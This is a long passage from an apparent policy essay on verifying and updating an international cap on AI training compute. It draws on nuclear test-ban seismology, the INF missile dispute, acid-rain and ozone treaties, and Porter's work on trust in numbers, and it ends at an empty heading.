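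The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that carries waves well. A bomb of a given size therefore shook distant seismometers harder in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

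Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give curves for both sites, with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who mistakenly uses the Nevada curve would calculate

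log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67

which makes *Y* about 465 kilotons. A test exactly at the limit would look more than three times too large.

Analysts in the 1970s did not have the Semipalatinsk curve, but an American test had already shown that the Nevada formula could greatly overstate yields at other sites. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula put it at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US government accepted that it needed a correction for Soviet tests and chose 0.2 units of magnitude, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40, according to *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987). On the curves above, the gap between the sites at 150 kilotons is 0.40. Subtracting only 0.2 from 6.08 gives a yield of about 265 kilotons, so a legal test would still have looked like a serious violation.

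Van der Vink and Paine say the correction was low because the government's scientific reviewers wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* instead accuses the Carter administration of adopting a correction to make the Soviets look compliant. It adds that within a year Soviet tests again seemed to exceed the limit by roughly a factor of two. But the 0.2 correction would make tests at exactly 150 kilotons appear to exceed the limit by a factor of 1.8.

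Evernden and Marsh checked the yields with waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects. Without a correction, P waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. With a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, the two methods roughly agreed, but the five largest recent tests still came out between 155 and 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought the local rock or small errors in the curves could account for this. Their results don't prove that every Soviet test was legal, but they show no sign of the violations by a factor of two or three that had alarmed Washington.

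The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and so did about the same number of American tests. Van der Vink directed that study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted to end testing, so neither was a neutral judge of the accusers. Stronger support comes from a statistical study by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and used the American tests. It also concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

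The Reagan administration nevertheless reported "likely" Soviet violations for years. Its officials also misread the error in the measurements. American methods were accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really be 300, as if Moscow could safely test at 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, and Moscow couldn't control which error occurred.

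The negotiators had foreseen the problem, and a 1974 protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area so that the other could correct its curve. But the exchange was to take place on ratification, which senators held up partly because they doubted the measurements. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

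### A cable beside the bomb

President Ronald Reagan wanted to measure yields at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, though van der Vink and Paine point out that misjudging the distance by one meter would change the result by about 50 kilotons.

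In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its test site. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a newspaper report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The State Department said the test was within the limit, but the Soviet news agency TASS reported an American "violation" and added that Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument Washington distrusted, had correctly shown 140. The American defense was sound, because a method with a 30 percent error will sometimes measure a legal test as slightly over the limit, but the same defense applied to Soviet tests.

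A new protocol in 1990 let each side measure any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, using cables at the site or seismic stations in the testing country. It also allowed site inspections for tests planned above 35 kilotons. Both thresholds were a third of the limit or less, so a government could send in technicians long before it had grounds to accuse its rival of a breach. If the rival held no tests above 50 kilotons in a given year, the government could still measure some of the rival's largest tests and keep its curves up to date.

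The protocol also treated explosions as one test if they occurred within a circle two kilometers wide and within a tenth of a second of each other, and the parties had to add their yields together. Otherwise a country could have set off two 140-kiloton bombs side by side and called them two legal tests.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiments led to ratification in December 1990. They probably helped, but the Cold War was also ending, and the Senate consented unanimously. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test that October, so nobody ever applied the new rules to a Soviet explosion.

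### 480 kilometers or more than 500

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Starting in 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a missile it later identified as the 9M729. In January 2019, Russian officers displayed the missile's launch tube near Moscow and told journalists that the 9M729 could fly 480 kilometers. The Americans, who maintained that it could fly well beyond 500, did not attend because a static display could not show the missile's range.

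Both governments accepted the figure of 500 kilometers, and the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. They disagreed about what had happened in Russian flight tests. The evidence came from American intelligence, most of which Washington kept secret, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

The facts were harder to establish because the treaty let either side test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each flight could look legal by itself. A demonstration for inspectors would also have proved little, since Russia could have filled only part of the tank.

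A different counting rule could have made the dispute depend more on observable events. If the treaty had banned from land any missile type that had ever flown more than 500 kilometers from any launcher, the flights from the fixed launcher would have been decisive. SALT II used a similar rule, counting each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its type had been tested. But the United States would still have had to show that the flights took place. It left the treaty in August 2019 without persuading Russia to admit anything. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials put one flight at more than 1,200 kilometers.

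### Counting the FLOP in one model

A compute limit could run into each of these problems. Engineers usually estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

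Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small language model from April 2024, has about 8 billion parameters, and the company trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The run would have been legal under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. But Meta also reported using 1.3 million hours of H100 time. A foreign analyst who knew only that figure and assumed the chips ran at 40 percent of top speed would have calculated 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and accused Meta of using nearly twice the limit. The hours fit the run's lower total only if the chips averaged about 15 percent of top speed. They may have run that slowly, or the hours may include other work. Either way, the analyst would have repeated the mistake made with the Nevada curve by applying a typical conversion to an atypical case.

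Even with full records, the total depends on what the treaty counts. The table shows how changing one rule at a time affects the total for a run the size of Llama 3 8B. The additions are hypothetical.

| Counting rule | Total FLOP | Below 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run only | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| The same run in 8-bit numbers, with each operation counted as half | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
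| Main run plus fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Main run plus the cost of having a 70-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion of the tokens | 1.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Main run plus a 70-billion-parameter teacher that processes every token | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training on 15 trillion tokens | 9.1 × 10^24 | No |

**Number format.** Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. US export rules for chips multiply operations by the number of bits, so a chip gets about the same score in either format. This weighting would be a mistake in a cap on training, because developers can train in 8 bits with little loss of quality and could then perform twice as many operations under the same cap. A plain count of operations is safer, and it should include operations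 on whole numbers so that developers can't avoid the cap by not using decimals.

**Parameters.** Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 for all of them. Only the smaller figure measures work the chips did, so the treaty has to specify that only the parameters in use count.

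Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Generating each token takes only two operations per parameter, but this adds up to a lot of compute when the generating model is large. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that most estimates cover only the final main training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. An American and a European developer could therefore report different totals for the same model while each following their usual practice. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps only the best, the rule has to count the compute used to generate all ten.

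In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. If the treaty counts the teacher's original training, it bans nearly every model distilled from a leading system. If it doesn't, a small, legal training run can produce a model with much of what the teacher learned. Adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's is an awkward compromise, because one teacher can train a thousand students. Prohibiting developers from training on the output of models above the cap would be clearer but hard to check, because text from those models is already all over the internet.

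**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Under MIRI's limit of 10^23 for further training, a developer could do this twice and would be in breach the third time, as long as the count never restarts. Other fine-tuning thresholds are meant to determine who is responsible for a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a model as new after more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. In a treaty cap, such rules would let a developer repeatedly add slightly less compute than the threshold.

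The treaty also needs a rule for counting separate training runs together, equivalent to the two-kilometer circle. Otherwise, ten companies could each train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and merge the results into one. A workable rule would add up all the training behind a model, whoever did it and wherever the chips were.

### How much error to allow

Suppose that outside analysts can estimate training compute to within a factor of two, as American seismologists could with yields. If *x* is the true size of a run, *L* the limit and *F* the error factor, the chance that the estimate comes out above the limit is

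*P* = 1 − Φ(1.96 × ln(*L*/*x*) / ln *F*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *F* = 2, this gives the following chances of a false accusation.

| True size of the run | Chance that the estimate exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| 100% of the limit | 50% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 2.5% |

Even if a country's companies keep their runs to half the limit, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look illegal if they carry out 20 a year.

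The parties could instead agree to accuse only when an estimate exceeds twice the limit. A run exactly at 10^24 FLOP would then have a 2.5 percent chance of causing a false alarm. But a run of 2 × 10^24 would go undetected half the time, and the parties could count on catching only runs of about 4 × 10^24 or more. Better measurement narrows this gap quickly. With an error factor of 1.3, they could accuse at 1.3 × 10^24 and reliably catch anything above 1.7 × 10^24. The European guidelines expect developers to estimate their own compute to within 30 percent, so such accuracy seems attainable for someone with the records.

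Combining independent methods also reduces error. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula by which *Z* methods, each with an error factor *K*, have a combined error factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. For AI, the methods could be token counts, chip logs and electricity use. But averaging reduces only random error. If every analyst assumes that chips run at 40 percent of top speed and they really run at 15, more estimates of the same kind will make the analysts more confident in the wrong answer. A government that knows about such a bias can exploit it, for example by running its chips faster than its rival assumes.

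Governments can correct for bias by calibrating their instruments. Each could train a small model of known size with the other's instruments attached to the chips, much as each side measured the other's nuclear explosion in 1988. The lesson of the 1974 protocol is that they should do this before the limit takes effect, without waiting for ratification.

The 1974 treaty also came with an understanding that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly. AI developers need less leeway because they can stop a run before it reaches the cap. A margin should therefore cover the other side's measurement errors, while the developer's own limit stays at 10^24.

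A second, much lower threshold for declaring runs, such as MIRI's 10^22 FLOP, makes most of this arithmetic unnecessary. If analysts estimate an undeclared run at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, they could be wrong by a factor of ten and the run would still be a breach, because it should have been declared. Precision matters only for declared runs near the cap, and inspectors would have the developer's records for those.

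### Inspecting the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published for MIRI, proposes that governments first locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and intelligence. They would track new chips from the factory and move large groups of chips into monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could take over some of the inspectors' work and reveal less about a company's business.

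An inspector at such a site still has to check that the developer's account of a training run is true. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a method in which each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the parameters it is working on. The developer gives inspectors a log of the training, and they rerun randomly chosen stretches of it on trusted chips to see whether the results match the fingerprints.

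As a rough example, a company with 10,000 H100s in a data center could divert 500 of them, or 5 percent, to a secret run. At 40 percent of top speed, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. If inspectors checked 60 randomly chosen chip-days from that period, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that the company could not account for. However, repeated runs rarely match exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. The parties would therefore have to agree on another measurement margin, for how close a match must be.

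A 2025 review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues describes six largely independent ways to verify AI agreements, ranging from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They found that many of the necessary devices had not yet been built or seriously tested. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on in-person inspections of data centers, which both governments would see as an opportunity for spying.

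Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference, which is using a finished model to answer questions. Scher and colleagues make this distinction the starting point for monitoring chips. In ordinary training, chips exchange huge amounts of data as they update the same parameters. Inference needs much less, so inspectors could often tell the two apart with instruments on the cables between chips. The difference is smaller with newer training methods, because the model spends much of its time writing trial answers, which is itself inference. A company could say that its chips were serving customers, and a rival with only satellite images would struggle to refute this, as the Americans struggled to prove the range of the 9M729.

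Undeclared data centers pose the same difficulty, and no rule for counting FLOP can remove it. The draft includes challenge inspections, in which a government that suspects a site can ask to see it. To make these useful, the parties could set a deadline for entry, such as 72 hours, and treat a refusal as a breach. The accusing government would then only have to show that its inspectors had arrived and had not been let in, without revealing its intelligence or proving what the chips had been doing.

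## Changing the number after signature

Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP may one day allow dangerous models even if inspectors enforce it perfectly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, who calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

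Changing the limit also has drawbacks. Rivals can rely on a number because it stays the same, so neither has to wonder what the other will treat as a breach next month. Every change reopens the bargaining, and by then each government knows whose companies are close to the limit. Environmental negotiators have dealt with this problem for decades because scientists' estimates of the danger often change after a treaty is signed.

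### Thirty percent for everyone

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulfur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and can fall as rain in another country. Twenty-one countries signed the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985) in Helsinki that July. Each promised to cut its sulfur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, to at least 30 percent below 1980 levels by 1993.

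A flat rate was easy to agree on. Ten countries, known as the "30 percent club", had already promised 30 percent cuts the year before. Each government could work out its obligation from its own figures, and nobody had to establish which country's smoke had killed the fish in a particular lake. The figure was also round, and Schuessler and van der Rijt cite it as an example of the appeal of such numbers.

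Scientists had a harder time defending the flat 30 percent cut. Acid does far more harm to lakes on Norwegian granite than to soil on limestone, which neutralizes it, so the damage from a ton of sulfur depends on where the wind carries it. The flat rate didn't account for this. There was also no evidence that a 30 percent cut would be enough to save the most sensitive lakes.

The choice of base year also mattered. Britain refused to sign, although it planned to cut emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s. A minister told Parliament that this would bring the total cut from the 1970 peak to 47 percent, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 04 July 1985 vol 82 c202W* (1985). These figures imply that British emissions had already fallen by about 24 percent between 1970 and 1980. If the treaty had used 1970 as its base year, Britain would have needed to cut emissions by only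 about 8 percent from 1980 levels.

Every party met the target, and together they had cut emissions by more than half by 1993. But France and Sweden had already cut theirs by more than 30 percent by the year they signed, France largely because it had switched to nuclear power. The limit therefore probably had less effect than the perfect compliance suggests.

### What the ground can absorb

In Oslo in 1994, governments replaced the flat rate with a different target for each country. They started from the critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly amount of pollution that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. Scientists estimated it for each square on a map of Europe.

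In many squares, no affordable policy could bring pollution down to the critical load. The negotiators therefore worked from a plan to close 60 percent of the gap between the load and what fell in 1990:

target = critical load + 0.4 × (1990 deposition − critical load)

If a square received 2 grams of sulfur per square meter in 1990 and could absorb 0.5 grams, its target would be 1.1 grams.

A computer model called RAINS then calculated the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet these targets everywhere. It used tables showing how much of each country's sulfur landed in each square and estimates of what it would cost each country to emit less. Under the final treaty, Germany had to cut emissions by 87 percent from 1980 levels by 2005 and Britain by 80 percent by 2010, while Greece could emit more than it had in 1980.

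The governments still used round numbers. Sixty percent was a political choice, and applying it to every square treated ecosystems equally instead of countries. The governments also departed from the model where its results were too demanding, and several, including Britain, got extra years. But they had to agree on only one political number and could leave most of the arithmetic to the model.

They had several reasons to trust the model by then. A European network had been measuring air and rain since the late 1970s. *A chronology of global air quality* explains that the network was designed to run for a long time, because the weather varies so much from year to year, and that it also modelled how much pollution each country sent to the others. Each government's own scientists mapped the critical loads on its territory using a common method, so no government had to rely on a foreign assessment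 of its soil. The model came from IIASA, a research institute in Austria that scientific academies from both sides of the Cold War had founded in 1972. Two other groups had built their own models, which gave broadly similar results.

The best evidence that this work mattered is that Britain signed the Oslo treaty after rejecting the flat rate. However, British electricity companies had begun replacing coal with cheaper natural gas in the early 1990s, which made the cuts much easier. It is also easier to trust a model when a mistake would cost money than when it might give a military rival an advantage.

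### Tightening without ratification

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their output of CFCs, which destroy ozone, by 1998. Its drafters expected to learn more, so they included a quick way to tighten the limits. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. Any party can then propose an adjustment, which it must circulate six months before the parties meet. If the parties try to reach consensus and fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change binds every party about six months later, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

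The procedure applies only to chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They used both methods in London in June 1990. The adjustment changed the halving of CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000 and took effect in March 1991. The amendment added other chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, and took effect in August 1992. In 1992 the parties also moved the end of CFC production in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996.

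In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to compromise, but falling costs were probably more important. Chemical companies had found substitutes, and a government that reluctantly accepted a faster schedule risked little more than higher refrigerator prices.

The separation between adjustments and amendments would be more useful to the United States and China than the voting rule. An AI treaty could let the parties lower the 10^24 figure quickly but require a full amendment to change what counts as training. A government would then know which terms could change without its legislature's approval. The two countries could not copy the voting rule unchanged, because in a treaty with two main parties a two-thirds majority would have to include both. Neither would let smaller countries outvote it on a technology it considers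 vital to its security.

### From 2 degrees to 1.5

Climate negotiators changed their temperature goal without a formal procedure for changing it. When they adopted the 2-degree goal in 2010, they agreed to consider 1.5 degrees later, because small island states feared that 2 degrees would put them underwater. A scientific review followed, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 governments promised to keep warming "well below" 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5. In 2018 the UN's climate panel estimated that more than 99 percent of coral reefs would be lost at 2 degrees, compared with 70 to 90 percent at 1.5. Governments emphasized the lower figure more in later decisions, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice cited those decisions when it called 1.5 degrees the agreed primary goal.

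So a number can change a lot while the treaty's text stays the same. But the temperature target was easy to change because each country still chose its own emissions cuts. Global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015, and 2024 was the first calendar year with an average temperature more than 1.5 degrees above the preindustrial level. A cap on training runs would be harder to lower, since a company would notice immediately that its next model had become illegal.

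### How fast a compute limit loses its meaning

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit *L* lets developers build after *t* years what would have taken

*L* × *r*^*t*

at signature. At a threefold yearly fall, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^25 after three years, which is more than it took to train GPT-4. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, who used data on models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study.

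Most of the newer estimates are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses recent work in which training efficiency doubles about every four and a half months, which is eight doublings in three years. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), found rates of 16- to 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025 and expected about twentyfold for the following year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated only about 2.5-fold, but half the weight in that average is on the cost of running models, which matters less for a cap on training.

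| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a limit of 10^24 permits after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 6.3-fold | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 10^27 |
| MIRI (Scher's forecast) | 20-fold | 8 × 10^27 |
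| MIRI (Scher's highest estimate) | 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 |

The last column gives the FLOP that the same ability would have required at signature. The largest figure is more than 10,000 times the smallest, so the parties could not know when they signed what their limit would permit three years later.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The 2024 estimate covers only the main training run, while Scher also included later training, where much of the recent improvement happened. He looked for models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. This is close to the measurement a treaty needs, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a very wide range when it compared models directly, and warned that a careless reading of its data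 could suggest improvement by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

A cap might itself slow the erosion, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Ho describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports the experiment, argues that much of the measured progress may come from companies' growing compute budgets, and less from new ideas than people assumed. Tadepalli interprets related results to mean that improvements that work equally well at every scale raise efficiency by only about 9 percent a year. If those were the only new improvements, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit the equivalent of just 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

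Counting on this would be risky. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Ho also thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, which companies could keep improving under a cap. In one early case of distillation, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Unless the parties forbade it, developers could keep distilling the large models that predate the treaty.

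Better methods also weaken the rule about hardware. Scher and colleagues note that the largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink as fast as the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the limit is 16 H100s at signature and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the equivalent limit three years later is about 0.6 of an H100, or roughly two to six ordinary gaming computers. This is why their draft restricts research. They doubt that any tolerable inspection system could work for more than a few years at that rate, and a sudden breakthrough like the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, would give less warning.

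### Who can change MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft gives the job of updating the numbers to a technical body led by a Director-General, who serves a four-year term. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, oversees the body. Either country can veto the body's decisions, and the council can dismiss the Director-General.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, which requires both governments to agree. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body may also test new models in secret to decide whether the thresholds need updating, a conference reviews the agreement every three years, and more fundamental changes need an amendment that both governments accept.

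Thirty days is short for an emergency cut. It could delay a run of 10^24 FLOP on a thousand H100s by only about as long as the run takes, and the company could keep its chips ready and start on day 31. The draft would also need a rule for runs already under way. If the limit fell to 3 × 10^23 FLOP after a run had used 5 × 10^23, the developer would be in breach without having done anything new.

The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Under one article the technical body "proposes" them, and under another it "may modify" the thresholds, subject to the same process. If a modification stands until somebody vetoes it, the thresholds can keep up with the science without either government acting, but if it needs their approval, the old number stays in place until they give it. The text should make clear which reading is right, because the parties could otherwise argue over it at a critical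 moment.

The veto makes the arrangement acceptable to both governments, but it also favors inaction. Suppose that American companies find a way to train much better models within 10^24 FLOP. The technical body would propose a lower limit, but Washington would have a strong incentive to call the evidence premature, because it could then benefit without breaking the treaty. China could do the same if its engineers were ahead.

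### A schedule fixed in advance

The parties could instead write future limits into the treaty. For example, the limit could fall tenfold every two years, from 10^24 FLOP at signature to 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after four. That is a cut of about 3.2-fold a year, close to the older estimate, and each limit is a power of ten that companies can plan around. The Montreal Protocol started with a schedule of this kind, which its parties later moved to earlier dates.

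Under MIRI's draft, either government can veto a lower limit, so a government that wants one has to persuade its rival. If the agreement instead schedules reductions in advance, the limit falls unless both governments agree to stop it, and a government that wants to keep the current limit has to persuade the other. The parties also agree to the schedule before either knows whose companies will benefit from the next breakthrough.

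The parties may pick the wrong rate. If the limit falls by a factor of *s* each year and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r*, the limit will permit (*r*/*s*)^*t* times as much as intended after *t* years. For example, if the limit falls threefold each year and the compute needed falls tenfold, a limit that started at 10^24 would permit the equivalent of 3.7 × 10^25 after three years, still far less than the 10^27 that a fixed limit would permit. If the compute needed fell only twofold each year, the same schedule would permit the equivalent of 3 × 10^23, less than a third of what the parties intended.

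A schedule also shows when enforcement will become impractical. If MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP fell at the same rate as the main limit, it would reach 10^20 after four years. One H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs that much computation in about three days, so a student with a single chip would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Few governments would enforce such a rule for long. Restrictions on research, if inspectors could enforce them, would delay this problem because the thresholds could then fall more slowly.

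Under a more ambitious treaty, the two governments could calculate each new limit from evidence, as the Oslo negotiators did. Each year they could train models at the current limit with the best permitted methods, test them on tasks that no developer has seen, and lower the limit by a formula if the scores had risen. But the Oslo model drew on more than fifteen years of shared measurements, while AI companies keep most of the relevant data secret. A formula may become possible after several years of joint testing, but the first treaty would probably have to do without one.

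### Signs that the number is failing

If the limit never changes, the warning sign is a permitted model that matches the best model that was over the limit at signature. To detect this, the governments could seal a set of test problems before signing and try them on the strongest permitted model each year. The wait probably won't be long. Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far better on a general knowledge test.

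MIRI's arrangement would visibly be in trouble the first time an emergency cut expired because one government refused to extend it. It is more likely that the technical body would stop proposing cuts it expects a government to veto, which would be harder to notice. Outsiders could detect this if they saw test scores rising while the limit stayed the same, but the draft keeps test details secret by default. The technical body could at least publish the date and size of every cut it proposes.

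The warning sign for a schedule that is too slow would be the same as for a fixed limit. A schedule that is too fast would probably lead to a rush of exemption requests before each step. A company that could no longer legally train a general model would have good reason to describe it as a medical one, which MIRI's draft could exempt. If a formula set the limit, trouble would start when the two governments reported different results from the same test, each favoring its own side.

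For rivals, a schedule of reductions that both can agree to speed up seems the safest of these designs, because the limit keeps falling even when they cannot agree. The Director-General's emergency power could supplement it, preferably for longer than thirty days and only to lower the limit.

All of these warnings could still come too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that nobody has a reliable way to tell when AI is approaching a point of no return, and classes progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. The parties therefore need to set the first limit low enough to allow for the time they will take to react. If they need a year to notice a problem and agree on a cut, and progress is tenfold a year, the limit has to start at no more than a tenth of the level they consider dangerous. They will have to estimate that level under uncertainty, as the groups that faced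 an uncertain threshold in the laboratory did.

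## When experts decide whether a ban is lifted

Before two governments lift a limit on AI training, someone has to establish that the danger has passed, and scientists are the obvious choice. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to explicit calculation when outsiders distrust their judgment. If he is right, the United States and China will want a formula for making this decision, while friendlier countries might accept a panel's opinion.

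### Engineers with powerful enemies

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, illustrates his thesis with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and canals. From 1936 the Corps could build a flood-control project only if it had calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs. It could be fairly relaxed about the calculation, because the members of Congress who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts. Then electricity companies and railroads, which stood to lose business, sent people to the hearings to attack its figures. The engineers had to explain their assumptions and methods.

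Having a method did not help an agency when a rival used a different one. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to whether irrigation or flood control would benefit more, but each agency calculated the benefits in its own way and their results contradicted each other. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a 1997 review of Porter's book, notes that each agency's analysis matched its own mandate. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Washington and Beijing could easily have a similar dispute if each brought its own measure of AI safety.

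Porter also considers replacing rules with expert judgment. A government could abolish its tax code and let "accountant-kings" decide what each citizen pays. He thinks they might do better than the code, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Experts can manage without strict rules mainly where they know and trust each other. Leading physicists, for example, judge new results largely by what they know of the researchers, according to the same review.

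One reply to Porter is that a formula only moves the judgment to an earlier stage. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, compares this to money laundering, because enough arithmetic makes a choice about values look neutral. Nguyen's examples include the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar is worth than a present one. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $6 million a year for 50 years. Whether it passes the test of 1936 depends on the discount rate, and measuring the river can't show which rate is right. At 3 percent, the benefits are worth about $154 million today, so the dam passes. At 7 percent, they are worth about $83 million, so it fails.

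Porter had conceded much of this. He wrote that accountants' routine calculations hide many judgments, and that it usually takes other experts to decide when somebody has broken the rules. But making the judgment earlier still helps rivals, because they can agree on a discount rate before they know which dams it will favor. The whaling dispute shows that conflict can continue even after scientists have agreed on a formula.

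### A formula for whales

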